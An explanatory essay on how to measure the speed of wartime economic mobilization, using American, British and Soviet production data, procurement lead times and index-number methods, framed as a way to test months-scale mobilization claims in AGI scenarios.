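# Measuring how fast economies mobilize for war, and testing the months-scale claims in AGI scenarios

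## What mobilization speed means and why one number cannot express it

Economic mobilization means shifting an economy's labour, plant and materials from civilian to military production, including by building new plant. Most of what historians know about its pace comes from the two world wars, when governments claimed a large part of national output for arms. Interest revived after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the United States tried to make more shells and missiles and found that some production lines sped up while others barely did. Mobilization also means calling up reserves and readying units, and the glossary of the U.S. Army's *Army Industrial Base Process* (2020) covers both senses in one entry. The two kinds of mobilization proceed at different speeds. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* recounts that American soldiers on manoeuvres in 1939 and 1940 carried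 broomsticks for rifles and used trucks as pretend tanks.

People who ask how fast a country mobilized may want to know when the first weapons arrived, how steeply output rose, how high it went, or how much of the economy mobilization took. A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Some scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), including *AI 2027*, claim industrial mobilization within months. Such a claim could be right about the first delivery but wrong by years about volume production, so testing it has to start with choosing a measure.

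### Surge is the smaller thing

Surge means raising output using only existing plants, for example by adding shifts. The U.S. Army defines it similarly, as faster deliveries "with existing facilities and equipment", assuming the government has only its peacetime legal powers. Usage elsewhere is looser. The U.S. Army's *Organic Industrial Base* notes that U.S. joint publications do not define the term. *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt 2026) proposes defining it as a time-bound increase in production or delivery rates without full-scale mobilization of the civilian economy, a definition under which a new missile factory could count as surge. Joint doctrine, as quoted in *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues 2020), uses one term, industrial base expansion, for faster work in existing plants, new production lines and new factories.

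Drawing the line at new plant is practical because it gives surge a ceiling. A factory that works one eight-hour shift five days a week runs for 40 of the week's 168 hours. Staffing it around the clock multiplies those hours by 4.2, and any further increase in output requires more output per hour or more plant. American artillery production rose ninefold between 1941 and 1943, according to figures that Cancian and colleagues reprint, so extra shifts alone are unlikely to explain the increase.

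This distinction also helps classify cases that a casual count would get wrong. Loidolt reports that sustained orders for the Patriot PAC-3 interceptor led industry to break ground on a new facility in 2019. It opened in late 2022, so someone counting from the invasion would mistake any output it added for a quick response by existing industry, when it came from three years of construction begun for other reasons. With Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, the error would run in the opposite direction. A production line existed on paper, but the Army had not bought the missile for 18 years, and the restart ran into obsolete parts and a shortage of skilled workers.

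Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, concludes that American industry cannot surge at the scale and speed a high-intensity war would require. The successes Loidolt describes are compatible with this conclusion. Production of GMLRS guided rockets, one of his better cases, rose 40 per cent from 2022 to 2024, a rate that doubles output in about four years.

### The chain from decision to use

Seven stages separate a government's intention from a weapon in use: political decision, appropriation, contract, plant and tooling, first delivery, volume production, and trained units in the field. The stages overlap, and a country may be at different stages for different weapons in the same month.

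The American build-up of 1940 shows how much the stages differ in length. On 16 May, six days after Germany attacked in the west, President Roosevelt asked Congress for the capacity to make at least 50,000 aircraft a year. By July, according to Cancian and colleagues, Congress had voted the money for 24,000 more planes. In July the government also signed its first contract for a new plant that it would own and a private firm would run. That contract was with DuPont, for smokeless powder, and one with Chrysler for a tank arsenal followed in August. The steps from request to contract therefore took about three months, although these dates come from different products and don't trace any one weapon. American forces did not have their full equipment until late 1943 or early 1944, some three and a half years after Roosevelt's request.

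Tooling up and raising output took much of that time. In the First World War, American industry typically needed 12 to 18 months to get from an initial order for artillery to quantity production. Aircraft in the late 1930s took roughly two years from design to quantity production, so France, which began placing $300 million of orders for American planes and engines in 1938, had received a third of them when the German offensive came. Some of the delay came from waiting for space in the factories and yards. Congress authorized a "Two-Ocean Navy" in July 1940, but the shipyards were already full, and more than half of the ships waited two years for their keels to be laid. Building time is therefore a poor measure of the total delay. A Liberty ship, the standard wartime freighter, took 105 days from keel to delivery in July 1942 and 40 by the end of the war, and neither figure includes the time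 it took to create the yard.

First delivery is the stage most easily made to look fast. The United States entered the First World War on 6 April 1917 and ten days later set up the Emergency Fleet Corporation to build merchant ships. The corporation's first steel ship arrived on 20 August, four and a half months after the country entered the war, but the corporation had requisitioned it partly built, and its keel had been laid in April 1916. The first steel ship under the corporation's own contracts came in January 1918, nine months after entry. By the Armistice in November 1918, the corporation had delivered 470 ships, about a fifth of the 2,312 it eventually completed, and production had not yet peaked. These are three accurate but different descriptions of the programme's speed.

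Production statistics tend to leave out the last stage. Of the 30,072 four-wheel-drive trucks that the Army ordered in that war, manufacturers had finished 12,498 by its end, and 9,420 had gone overseas. They had also built 11,754 aeroplanes, but spare parts for only about a third of them. In late 1940, when foreign buyers were taking part of the supply, a shortage of aircraft halved the quotas for training American pilots. Factories can also turn out incomplete weapons. In the lecture slides *World War II*, Harrison (2019) quotes American officers who warned in March 1942 of "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns".

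Historians disagree about which stage delayed American mobilization. Gropman blames administration, because the government set up its first mobilization agency in August 1939 and did not arrive at its final supervisory body until May 1943. In *The Paradox of Planning*, Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) re-examine the Controlled Materials Plan, the central planning scheme that standard accounts credit with rescuing war production, and conclude that it was too little and too late to explain the success. They suggest that the delay in munitions may have been inevitable. The dates give this view some support, since output peaked within about a year of the last reorganization, and much of the plant behind that peak must have been ordered well before it. Better management may still have brought more output sooner, which would be a weaker version of Gropman's complaint. The disagreement matters for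 any claim about faster mobilization in future, because better organization can shorten delays caused by administrative confusion much more than delays caused by the time it takes to build factories and make tools.

### Four questions and their measures

Each of the questions inside "how fast?" has its own measure.

| Question | Measure | American example |
|---|---|---|
| How long until the first output? | Decision-to-output lag: the time from a stated decision to a stated level of delivered output | Nine months from the declaration of war in 1917 to the first steel ship under Emergency Fleet Corporation contracts |
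| How steep was the growth? | Annual multiplier (one year's output divided by the previous year's), or the doubling time | Combat aircraft, 1942 to 1943: a multiplier of 2.2, or a doubling in about 11 months |
| How high was the peak? | Highest level of the munitions output index, reported with the time to peak | A peak in late 1943 and early 1944 |
| How much of the economy did it take? | Military burden: military spending as a share of GDP or national income | 42 per cent in 1943 |

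The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual multiplier). It restates the multiplier in a unit that is easier to compare with a claim about months, but it assumes steady growth, and wartime growth is not steady. The American multiplier for combat aircraft, for example, fell to 1.4 the following year. A lag means little unless its start and end points are specified, and the choice of start date alone can change it by years. The munitions output index combines the volume of all weapons and supplies into a single series, so whoever builds it must decide how many rifles equal a bomber.

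The answers can diverge widely, as they do for the United States in the Second World War. Gropman writes that American factories at their peak made munitions almost equal to the combined total of the country's allies and enemies. Yet the United States put a lower share of its national income into the war than Britain, the Soviet Union or Germany. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, puts the American military burden in 1943 at 42 per cent, against 55 for Britain, 61 for the Soviet Union and 70 for Germany.

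Size accounts for most of the gap. Harrison estimates 1943 GDP, in international dollars at 1990 prices, at 1,399 billion for the United States and 426 billion for Germany. Multiplying these figures by the burdens gives war spending of about 590 billion for the United States and 300 billion for Germany. This is rough, since the shares and the GDP figures rest on different price bases and military spending includes soldiers' pay as well as weapons, but no plausible correction would reverse the order. A government with a big economy can outproduce everyone with a moderate effort, so the burden is a good measure of strain and political will but a bad measure of how many aircraft a country will produce.

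Ranking countries by growth in output gives yet another order. On Harrison's figures, German output of combat aircraft rose 77 per cent from 1943 to 1944, while American output rose 37 per cent. By that measure Germany was mobilizing faster than the United States in the fifth year of the war, but it made 34,100 aircraft that year, compared with 74,100 in the United States.

Even the date of the peak depends on what is counted. American production of tanks and self-propelled guns fell from 38,500 in 1943 to 20,500 in 1944, while aircraft output was still rising. The peak of "late 1943 to early 1944" is for total output, and few individual weapons may have peaked then.

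### Where the numbers come from

Four kinds of source supply these measures, and they are best at different things.

Production counts record finished weapons by type and year, so they show growth and peaks. Harrison's standard comparative table for the Second World War takes its figures for ground and air munitions from a Soviet official history of the war, those for warships mainly from the British historian Richard Overy, and those for Italy from the economic historian Vera Zamagni. To show the build-up over time, Harrison uses a separate compilation for each of Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and plots each country's output as a percentage of its own peak. This shows timing clearly but removes differences in scale, because every country reaches 100.

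Budget accounts record when money is appropriated, contracted and paid, so they date the early steps of mobilization that production counts miss. Their weakness is that money is spent before weapons are delivered. Government statisticians and the armed services compile most of these accounts. Cancian and colleagues built their own data set on current American production from the Pentagon's procurement justification books.

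The denominator of the military burden is national income, and estimates of it for the 1930s and 1940s are largely reconstructions by later scholars. Harrison takes most of his 1938 GDP figures from the economist Angus Maddison and extends them through the war with indices from specialists on each country. He calls the 1938 figures "indicative, but not precise".

Plant surveys estimate what factories could make, rather than recording what they made. According to Gropman, by 1940 planners in the American War Department and elsewhere had surveyed 30,000 firms that supplied 70,000 items the Army needed. Of the four sources, only plant surveys provide much information before a mobilization begins, and their accuracy depends on how candid and well informed the firms were.

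Errors in any of these directly affect the measure of speed, and they can be large. Cancian and colleagues write that American machine-gun production grew nearly a hundredfold, from 8,819 in 1942 to 799,000 in 1944. Harrison gives the same figure for 1944 but 662,000 for 1942, an increase of about a fifth. Since they agree on 1944, the figure of 8,819 most likely belongs to an earlier year or a narrower category of gun. Cancian and colleagues also date an output of 29,497 tanks to 1944 in their text but to 1943 in their table. Harrison's series peaks in 1943, which supports the table. The error would change the time to peak by a year, in a war that the United States fought for less than four years.

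Correct figures can also mislead when they cover periods of different lengths. Harrison's American figures for 1941 cover only December. He lists 1,400 combat aircraft for that month and 24,900 for all of 1942, an apparent multiplier of 18. Scaling December up to a full year reduces the multiplier to about 1.5.

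## Choosing the start and end dates of a lag

American industry took 7 months or 56 months to mobilize for the Second World War, depending on the start and end dates. It took 7 months from Pearl Harbor to reach half of peak munitions output, and 56 months from Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940 to reach peak ammunition output. Both figures come from the same monthly statistics, so an analyst who chooses the dates after seeing the results can support almost any view of how fast the country mobilized.

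The remedy is to choose four things before calculating the lag: the event that starts the count, the level of output that ends it, the frequency of the data, and the stages to report separately. The start should be an event with a recorded date, such as a speech, a law, a contract or a declaration of war. The end can be the first delivery, half of peak output or the peak itself. The stages should be reported separately because two countries with the same total lag may have lost time for different reasons, such as slow contracting in one and slow factory construction in the other.

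For volume production, the best end point is usually the date when output reaches half its peak. Output tends to be rising steeply then, so the date is clear, whereas the last stretch before a peak can be very flat. *A Volume Index of the Total Munitions Output of the United Kingdom* (Harrison 1989) gives a quarterly index compiled from wartime records. British output had reached 82 per cent of its peak by the second quarter of 1942, but took another 21 months to reach the peak itself, in the first quarter of 1944.

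### Annual figures hide the turning points

Historians have drawn a wrong conclusion from annual data in this case. Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 book shaped the standard account of American mobilization, noted that munitions output rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, and credited the Controlled Materials Plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this against the monthly index of the War Production Board, the agency that oversaw wartime industry. Output had reached 86 per cent of its wartime maximum by July 1943, the month the plan became compulsory. Most of the growth that Janeway attributed to the plan had happened before then.

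Annual figures also put the peak in the wrong year. At constant prices the Board's total was $56.4 billion for 1943 and $61.3 billion for 1944, which suggests a peak around the middle of 1944, but the monthly index peaked in late 1943. The annual total was higher for 1944 because output started 1943 far below its peak and stayed fairly close to it through 1944. Using the annual figures would lengthen the measured time to peak by more than half a year.

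Very frequent data have a different problem, which is that holidays and production deadlines can distort them. The British Ministry of Production's weekly munitions index fell from 120 to 85 in the first week of August 1943 because of a public holiday, then rose to 144 by the first week of September. Harrison adds that factories bunched their output at the end of each month to meet monthly programmes. Monthly or quarterly figures are a reasonable compromise, though shipyards complete warships so irregularly that even quarterly totals fluctuate.

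Landon-Lane and Rockoff list employment and output per worker in the US munitions industry for scattered months. They calculated output per worker by dividing a monthly index of munitions output by employment, so multiplying the two recovers the index, apart from rounding. With December 1943 set at 100, munitions output was 5 in September 1940, 15 in September 1941, 59 in September 1942 and 91 in September 1943. A straight line between the 1941 and 1942 values reaches 50, half the December 1943 level, in about July 1942, a date that could be off by a month or so but not by half a year.

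### The American case with three start dates

The peak also needs a date, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff write only that most series peaked in "late 1943". For total munitions, one of their statistical tests puts the change in the growth trend in October 1943 and another puts it in December, so November is a reasonable midpoint.

| Level of output | May 1940: call for 50,000 aircraft | March 1941: Lend-Lease | December 1941: Pearl Harbor |
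|---|---|---|---|
| Half of peak (about July 1942) | 26 months | 16 months | 7 months |
| 86 per cent of peak (July 1943) | 38 months | 28 months | 19 months |
| Peak, all munitions (about November 1943) | 42 months | 32 months | 23 months |
| Peak, aircraft (March 1944) | 46 months | 36 months | 27 months |
| Peak, ammunition (January 1945) | 56 months | 46 months | 37 months |

One argument for starting the lag in May 1940 is that Roosevelt then set a public target for aircraft far beyond what industry could make, and money and contracts followed within about three months. He also created the National Defense Advisory Commission that month to speed up munitions contracts. However, a target for aircraft falls short of a decision to mobilize the whole economy. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, which is hard to reconcile with a year and a half of serious mobilization.

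Lend-Lease was the law that let the president send arms to other countries without immediate payment. According to Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, Roosevelt signed it on 11 March 1941, when Britain had almost run out of money to buy weapons. The programme eventually supplied more than $48 billion of goods, about two-thirds of it to the British Empire. A study of foreign demand for American arms could well start with the signing, but it seems the weakest of the three start dates for mobilization in general, because Britain and France had been buying heavily from American factories before the law removed a limit on such orders.

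Pearl Harbor is the conventional start date for American mobilization, but Roosevelt had already tried four mobilization agencies before the attack. Planners between the wars had counted from an "M-Day", the first day of mobilization, which they treated as the same thing as a declaration of war. Gropman reports that they found it inconceivable that the country would begin earlier. Because their plans were built around a single day, they were of little use for a gradual build-up.

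There is also statistical evidence for using Pearl Harbor as the start date. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find a break in January 1942 in the trend of total munitions and most of its components. The total rose by 0.65 index points a month before the break and by 4.35 after it. Vehicles show no clear break, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that the army could buy trucks straight from civilian production lines without waiting for new factories.

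This evidence is weaker than it looks because the tests measure growth in index points. Output that doubles at regular intervals adds more points each month, so these tests can show a change of pace even when the growth rate is constant. The index values worked out above imply that munitions output doubled about every eight months in the year to September 1941 and about every six months in the following year. The attack sped up the build-up, but output was already doubling about every eight months before it, so the build-up had clearly begun earlier.

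Foreign orders complicate all three dates. The War Production Board's index includes weapons bought by the Allies, so output at the end of the lag partly reflects decisions made in London and Paris before any of the American start dates. Subtracting foreign purchases would not fully correct for this, because the remaining output would still depend in part on factories and trained workers that those purchases had paid for.

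Plants built before the chosen start date also make a lag look shorter, and this affects the count from Pearl Harbor most. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* (Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt) reprints Federal Reserve indexes in which aircraft output in 1941 was 6.3 times its 1939 level, and output of explosives and ammunition 4.2 times. War production rose from 2 per cent of total American output in 1939 to 10 per cent in 1941. The 23 months from Pearl Harbor to the peak followed 19 months of ordering weapons and building government-owned plants to make them.

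The right start date depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about a government that decides to rearm from a peacetime economy, May 1940 is the closest match. Counting from Pearl Harbor measures only how fast output can rise in a country that goes to war after arming for a year and a half. That is a legitimate measure, but it should not be treated as the whole lag.

The choice of start date also affects comparisons between countries. On Harrison's index, Britain reached half of its peak in the autumn of 1941, about two years after it declared war. The United States took 26 months to reach half of its peak if we count from May 1940, or 7 months if we count from Pearl Harbor. An author could therefore argue that the two countries were about equally fast, or that the United States was more than three times as fast. Britain's declaration of war is also a flawed start date, because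 the weight of aircraft that British factories completed had already risen 4.7-fold between the first quarter of 1938 and the last quarter of 1939.

### When a peak marks falling demand

In the American case, time to peak mostly measures how long the government took to decide that it had enough munitions, rather than how long the economy took to reach its limit. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that by July 1943 munitions production was sufficient for victory or soon would be, and that officials were preparing to cut it.

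Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October 1943 and steel in March 1944. Production then fell because customers cut their orders, even though the mills could have made more. Aircraft manufacturers began using up their stocks of metal because they expected drastic cuts.

Employment figures support the same conclusion. The munitions industry employed 10.3 million people in December 1943 and 9.1 million a year later, but output per worker was almost 4 per cent higher at the end of 1944. If the industry had kept its whole workforce at that level of productivity, output would have slightly exceeded the 1943 peak. The argument is rough because the workers who left may have been less productive than average, and employment could in principle have fallen because of a shortage of workers as well as of orders. But it does show that factories had not become less able to produce.

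Ammunition output comes close to testing whether industry had reached capacity in late 1943. If it had, ammunition output should not have risen much afterwards, whatever the army wanted. But output kept rising with demand and peaked in January 1945. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute this to the late start of heavy American fighting in Europe, the German counteroffensive of December 1944, and officials who had underestimated how long the enemy would resist. The Federal Reserve series that Losman and colleagues reprint instead shows explosives and ammunition down by almost half in 1944. It covers a broader category, which may explain the difference, but anyone dating the peak should check what the series includes.

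Britain's peak probably had more to do with real limits. About every six months, its planners drew up manpower budgets comparing the number of workers munitions programmes would need with the number available. According to Harrison, they invariably had to scale the programmes down. British output also peaked in early 1944 and declined slowly, so the output curve alone doesn't show whether a country ran short of workers or orders, but data on orders, employment and stocks of materials can.

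Uncertainty about the ceiling is another reason to prefer the halfway mark. Suppose American industry could have produced a fifth more than it ever did. Half of that higher ceiling is 60 per cent of the actual peak, a level that output reached around September 1942, only about two months after it passed half of the actual peak. We don't know when industry would have reached the higher ceiling itself.

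### When a build-up enters the accounts

*Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?* (Briganti, Brunet and Sellemi, 2026) measures how far American defence spending lags the decisions behind it. It opens with Winston Churchill telling the House of Commons in December 1951 that Britain would not manage to spend its £1,250 million defence budget that year, and that he had never seen a munitions programme keep up with its plans. The paper's findings matter for dating mobilizations because part of the delay comes from accounting rules.

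An American defence purchase appears in official figures first as budget authority, which is the legal power to make contracts for a given purpose, and then as a contract award. The national accounts record it as a government purchase only when the contractor delivers the weapon.

The national accounts usually count an unfinished aircraft or missile as part of the contractor's inventory until delivery. If a firm completes a $100 million order evenly over four quarters, the work adds $25 million to business inventories, and therefore to GDP, in each quarter, while recorded government spending on the order stays at zero. On delivery, inventories fall by $100 million and government investment rises by the same amount, which leaves GDP unchanged. Someone who looked only at government spending would therefore miss a year of production.

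Economists became interested in this while debating whether military spending raises or lowers private consumption. One common method uses a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each quarter's spending from past values of spending and other economic series. Any spending the equations don't predict is treated as a shock and dated to the quarter in which it appears. Ramey (2011), in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*, suspected that the public had known about this spending for some time before then. She compared the shocks with four dates on which *Business Week* had suddenly begun to forecast large, politically driven increases in defence spending: the outbreak of the Korean War, the escalation in Vietnam in early 1965, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

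She tested whether each series helps to predict the other. The war dates predicted the supposed surprises (p = 0.012), but the reverse was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Professional economists' forecasts from four quarters earlier also predicted the surprises. For example, North Korea invaded in June 1950, and by August *Business Week* was forecasting that defence spending would more than triple by fiscal year 1952, but the large statistical shock came only in the first quarter of 1951.

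The first big shock came two quarters after the news for Korea, two for Vietnam, three for Afghanistan and seven for September 2001. The last lag is probably too long, since the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was a separate decision. Ramey then repeated the analysis with her four start dates moved to match the late shocks. This error of a few quarters changed the estimated effect on consumption and real wages from a fall to a rise.

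Ramey attributes the delay to how the Pentagon buys weapons. It spends at least several months deciding what it needs, takes more time to choose the main contractors, and then pays out the money slowly. In *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?* (2023), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, Briganti and Sellemi found that contracts did not affect recorded government spending until the government paid on delivery, two to three quarters after the award.

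For the 2026 version, with Gillian Brunet as a third author, they measured the lag by comparing yearly changes in military contracts and in recorded procurement from 1947 to 2019, shifting one series in time until the two matched best. Procurement trailed contracts by about three quarters. Budget authority moved with contracts within the same fiscal year and led recorded defence spending by about a year. Because budget authority is an annual figure, they used the timing of contracts to divide it into quarters. The resulting measure runs three to four quarters ahead of the official spending series.

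Briganti and colleagues also use a small model to show why this delay is hard to remove after the fact. Let C(t) be contract activity in period t, and suppose that the accounts record a fraction λ of it one period late. Recorded spending is then

G(t) = (1 − λ) × C(t) + λ × C(t − 1).

Working out this period's contracts from the accounts requires subtracting what carried over from the last period, which depends on that period's contracts, and so on back in time. Each step multiplies an initial error by λ/(1 − λ). The error fades if λ is below one half, but if λ is 0.6 it grows by half at each step, and the spending figures don't contain enough information to date the orders. Briganti and colleagues find that λ is above one half in annual defence data.

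Their lag of three quarters may not apply elsewhere. They had no direct contract data before 1951, so they estimated the earlier values mainly from aircraft workers' hours and recorded procurement, and this estimate covers the jump in contracts at the start of the Korean War. Their annual series for budget authority goes back to 1938, but the measured lags come from the years after 1947. Wartime factories working around the clock may have delivered sooner. A count from budget authority to recorded spending is also fairly sure to err on the long side, because it includes a bookkeeping delay that a count of finished weapons leaves out.

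### Lead times in procurement budgets

American procurement budgets split the wait between funding and weapons delivery into two periods. Administrative lead time runs from the start of the fiscal year to the award of a contract, and production lead time runs from the award to the first delivery. Their sum is the planned lag from decision to output for a single order, if the start of the fiscal year is treated as the date of the decision.

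Suppose a missile has an administrative lead time of 6 months and a production lead time of 24 months, and the factory delivers each year's order evenly over 12 months. The first missile then arrives 30 months after funding, and the last after about 42. If Congress doubles the order, the first extra missile still arrives no sooner than month 30, unless the firm already has spare parts or half-finished missiles on hand. Faster paperwork can shorten the 30-month wait by at most 6 months.

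These lead times assume a working production line with suppliers in place, so they exclude the time needed to build a new factory or restart a dormant line such as Stinger's. They also end at the first delivery. Briganti and colleagues find that, in data since 2000, the median dollar of American defence procurement is in a contract that takes 5.4 years from award to final delivery, because a few very large contracts dominate the total. Most of the weapons can therefore take a long time to arrive even when the lead time is short.

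### From a multiplier to a doubling time

A doubling time needs dates just as much as a lag does. If output doubles every d months, then over m months it grows by a factor of

M = 2^(m/d).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln M = (m/d) × ln 2, and therefore

d = m × ln 2 / ln M.

Setting m to 12 gives the formula for annual multipliers. The general version works for a period of any length, so it is more useful with quarterly data.

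Harrison's quarterly figures show British munitions output rising 4.2-fold between the last quarter of 1939 and the first quarter of 1942, which is a doubling about every 13 months over those 27 months. By the first quarter of 1941, about 18 months into the war, output was 2.7 times its level in the last quarter of 1939. His abstract says output rose fourfold in the first 18 months of the war, which would mean a doubling every 9 months. That is probably a slip in the summary, and the quarterly figures are more trustworthy.

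Even 13 months is an average over very different phases.

| Period | Growth in British munitions output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1939 to the third quarter of 1940 | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| Third quarter of 1940 to third quarter of 1941 | 1.3 times | 30 months |
| Third quarter of 1941 to first quarter of 1942 | 1.4 times | 13 months |
| First quarter of 1942 to first quarter of 1944 | 1.6 times | 37 months |

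Some of this unevenness comes from warships, whose completions were unusually low in the first quarter of 1942, but the overall slowdown is real. The early burst is a poor guide to later growth. If Britain's output had doubled every 9 months from the end of 1939 until the peak in early 1944, it would have grown about 50-fold, rather than the actual 6.5-fold.

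## Building an index of munitions output

Rifles, ships and aircraft have no natural common unit, so the growth rates and doubling times for total munitions in the last section all depend on how output is measured. For example, a Stirling bomber weighed eleven times as much as a Spitfire fighter but took only five times as many hours to build, so it counts as eleven Spitfires in an index based on weight and five in one based on labour. If a country is switching from fighters to bombers, its output will therefore seem to grow much faster by weight than by labour.

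### From deliveries to a single series

An index of munitions output starts with a list of items. Nobody can price everything an army uses, so every list has gaps. The British wartime index left out the building of airfields, although airfields were a large part of what Britain provided for American forces. A gap distorts measured growth only if the missing items grew faster or slower than the rest. Sometimes one item has to represent a whole category. *The volume of Soviet munitions output, 1937-1944* (Harrison 1989) uses a count of shells and mines to represent all ammunition.

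The next step is to count deliveries. British statisticians counted an aircraft in a week's output if it had passed a flying test by midday on Saturday, so a few days of bad weather could lower that week's figure. Warships are harder to count weekly because they take many months to build. The British estimated weekly warship output from shipyard employment four and a half months earlier, assuming that a typical ship took nine months to build.

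The index then weights the counts and adds them up. The weights can be prices, production costs, hours of labour or numbers of workers, all of which roughly measure the resources used to make a weapon, but not how useful it was. Austin Robinson, the economist who designed the British index, recalled that one could always raise the total by "producing more of things that were not wanted".

New models have no price in the base year. The usual solution is to compare a new model's price with those of older models at a time when factories made both, and to use the ratio to calculate a notional base-year price. Harrison did this for the Il-2, a Soviet ground-attack aircraft for which he had prices only from 1942 and 1943. Soviet planners instead added each new product to their list of "fixed prices of 1926/27" at its price when it was introduced. Weapons changed so quickly that by 1940 the list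 probably contained no munitions with an actual price from 1926/27.

The index also needs a rule for counting spare parts and repairs. If it counts only complete aircraft, a factory can raise its measured output by making fewer spares. If it counts a repaired aircraft as a new one, output rises whenever more damaged aircraft come back from the front. A repair that takes a fifth of the hours needed to build a new aircraft should count as a fifth of an aircraft.

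Few series cover the whole period being studied, so historians link several together. Suppose one series ends in 1939 at 80 and another begins in 1939 at 100. Multiplying the second by 0.8 joins them and preserves the growth rate within each. *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2016), by Ristuccia and Tooze, extends German figures forward to 1944 with indices from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, and backward with series by other scholars. If the linked series cover different goods, an apparent change in growth near the join may come from the switch between series.

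### Early prices and late prices

When the weights are prices, the statistician has to decide which year's prices to use. Call the early quantities and prices q₀ and p₀, and the late ones q₁ and p₁. The base-weighted index, named after Laspeyres, values both years' output at early prices:

L = Σ(p₀ × q₁) / Σ(p₀ × q₀).

The end-weighted index, named after Paasche, values both at late prices:

P = Σ(p₁ × q₁) / Σ(p₁ × q₀).

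Take an invented country that makes only aircraft and shells.

| Item | Early quantity | Late quantity | Early price | Late price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Shells | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |

At early prices, output rises from 100 × 10 + 1,000 × 1 = 2,000 to 1,000 × 10 + 2,000 × 1 = 12,000, a factor of 6.0. At late prices, the same quantities give a rise from 1,500 to 7,000, a factor of 4.7.

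The results differ because the choice of prices changes the weight given to aircraft. Aircraft output grew tenfold and shell output doubled, so total growth is a weighted average of 10 and 2. Aircraft make up half of the starting output at early prices, which gives an average of 6, but a third at late prices, which gives 4.7.

In wartime, the items whose output grows fastest are often those whose costs fall most, because costs tend to fall as factories build more of the same thing. Early weights value a mass-produced weapon at its high initial cost, which overstates growth relative to a measure based on its final cost. Late weights have the opposite bias. A careful author reports both results or their geometric mean, which is 5.3 here.

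Spending would be a worse guide than either index. It rose from 2,000 to 7,000, a factor of 3.5, which understates the increase in output because prices fell. Dividing by a price index corrects for this. If late output would have cost 12,000 at early prices but actually cost 7,000, prices fell to 58 per cent of their early level, and 3.5 divided by 0.58 again gives 6.0.

Confusingly, "base" can also mean the reference date, when the index equals 100. This date need not fall in the year that supplies the weights. Moving it multiplies every value by the same number, so growth between any two dates stays the same, but the move can affect which dates readers compare.

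### The British index

Robinson ran the Programmes Division of Britain's Ministry of Production and built his index in 1942 to track current output. The ministry kept it so secret that even the Central Statistical Office never received it. Walter Layton, the minister's chief adviser, insisted on having figures up to midday on Saturday by nine on Monday morning, so Robinson needed an index that his staff could calculate in a few minutes. He combined a fixed-price index of army equipment, the weight of completed aircraft and the delayed shipyard employment figure. He weighted them by each supply department's share of munitions workers in early 1942, roughly 41 per cent for the army, 37 for aircraft and 22 for the navy.

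Harrison extended the index back to the end of 1939 and replaced its weakest parts. He adjusted the weight of aircraft for the hours they took to build, which corrects the comparison between the Stirling and the Spitfire, and he used the tonnage of completed warships instead of shipyard employment. The 6.5-fold rise to early 1944 given in the last section comes from this revised index.

Harrison calculated the index with employment weights from early 1941 and again with weights from early 1944. The index grew 6.51 times with the early weights and 6.50 times with the late ones. The results probably agree because the components grew by similar amounts. Between late 1939 and early 1944, output of army equipment grew about 7.0 times, aircraft 6.1 times and warships 6.5 times. Any weights would have produced an answer between 6.1 and 7.0, so the agreement is not strong confirmation of the index.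 Harrison's test also didn't vary the weights inside each group, such as the fixed prices used to add guns to ammunition, and these could matter more.

Changing the reference quarter would have had a bigger effect on how the index looks. Robinson set the first quarter of 1942 at 100, and British yards happened to complete only 68,000 tons of warships that quarter, compared with 154,000 in the one before. When Harrison added tonnage to a reconstruction of Robinson's index, the early 1944 peak rose from 156 to 178. He attributes the whole difference to low warship completions in the reference quarter.

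Harrison found no way to allow for quality. Some improvements even lowered measured output, since a lighter aircraft might fly faster and carry more bombs but counted as a smaller quantity of aircraft. He therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on growth. For the weights, he also had to assume that a worker added the same value in a shipyard as in a shell factory, because the government had never published a breakdown of its wartime military spending.

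### The Soviet index

An official Soviet history published in 1965 put munitions output in 1944 at 2.5 times its 1940 level. Harrison doubted this because the counts of individual weapons had risen much more. Soviet factories made four times as many military aircraft in 1944 as in 1940 and more than ten times as many armoured vehicles. A shift towards cheaper types could not explain the gap, since only the aircraft industry had shifted that way, and only slightly.

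His explanation is that the official index measured spending. From 1941 it tracks the defence commissariat's spending on munitions at current prices almost exactly. Those prices were falling fast. A T-34 tank cost 269,500 roubles in 1941 and 135,000 in 1943, and the price of the heavier KV fell from 635,000 to 225,000 over the same period.

Soviet financial records allow a correction like the one in the worked example, because they list how much the government saved each year by paying that year's prices instead of the previous year's. In 1942 it spent 34.0 billion roubles on munitions and saved 10.0 billion, so the same weapons would have cost 44.0 billion at 1941 prices, and prices had fallen to 34.0/44.0, or 77 per cent, of their 1941 level. Multiplying the yearly ratios together puts 1944 prices at 69 per cent of the 1941 level. Spending in 1944 was 3.0 times that of 1940, and dividing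 by 0.69 gives a volume of munitions purchases 4.4 times that of 1940, provided that prices changed little between 1940 and 1941. Harrison regards 4.4 as an upper limit for production, because the spending included imported weapons and excluded naval munitions, whose output fell.

He then built a new index from 15 series of physical weapons output and one of naval spending corrected for prices. By this index, output in 1944 was 4.35 times its 1940 level at 1941 prices and 4.0 times at 1944 prices. Early weights give the higher figure, as expected, but the gap is only about 9 per cent. A likely reason is that most Soviet weapons became much cheaper at the same time. The choice of weights matters only when *relative* prices change, so a general fall of about half would not affect either index.

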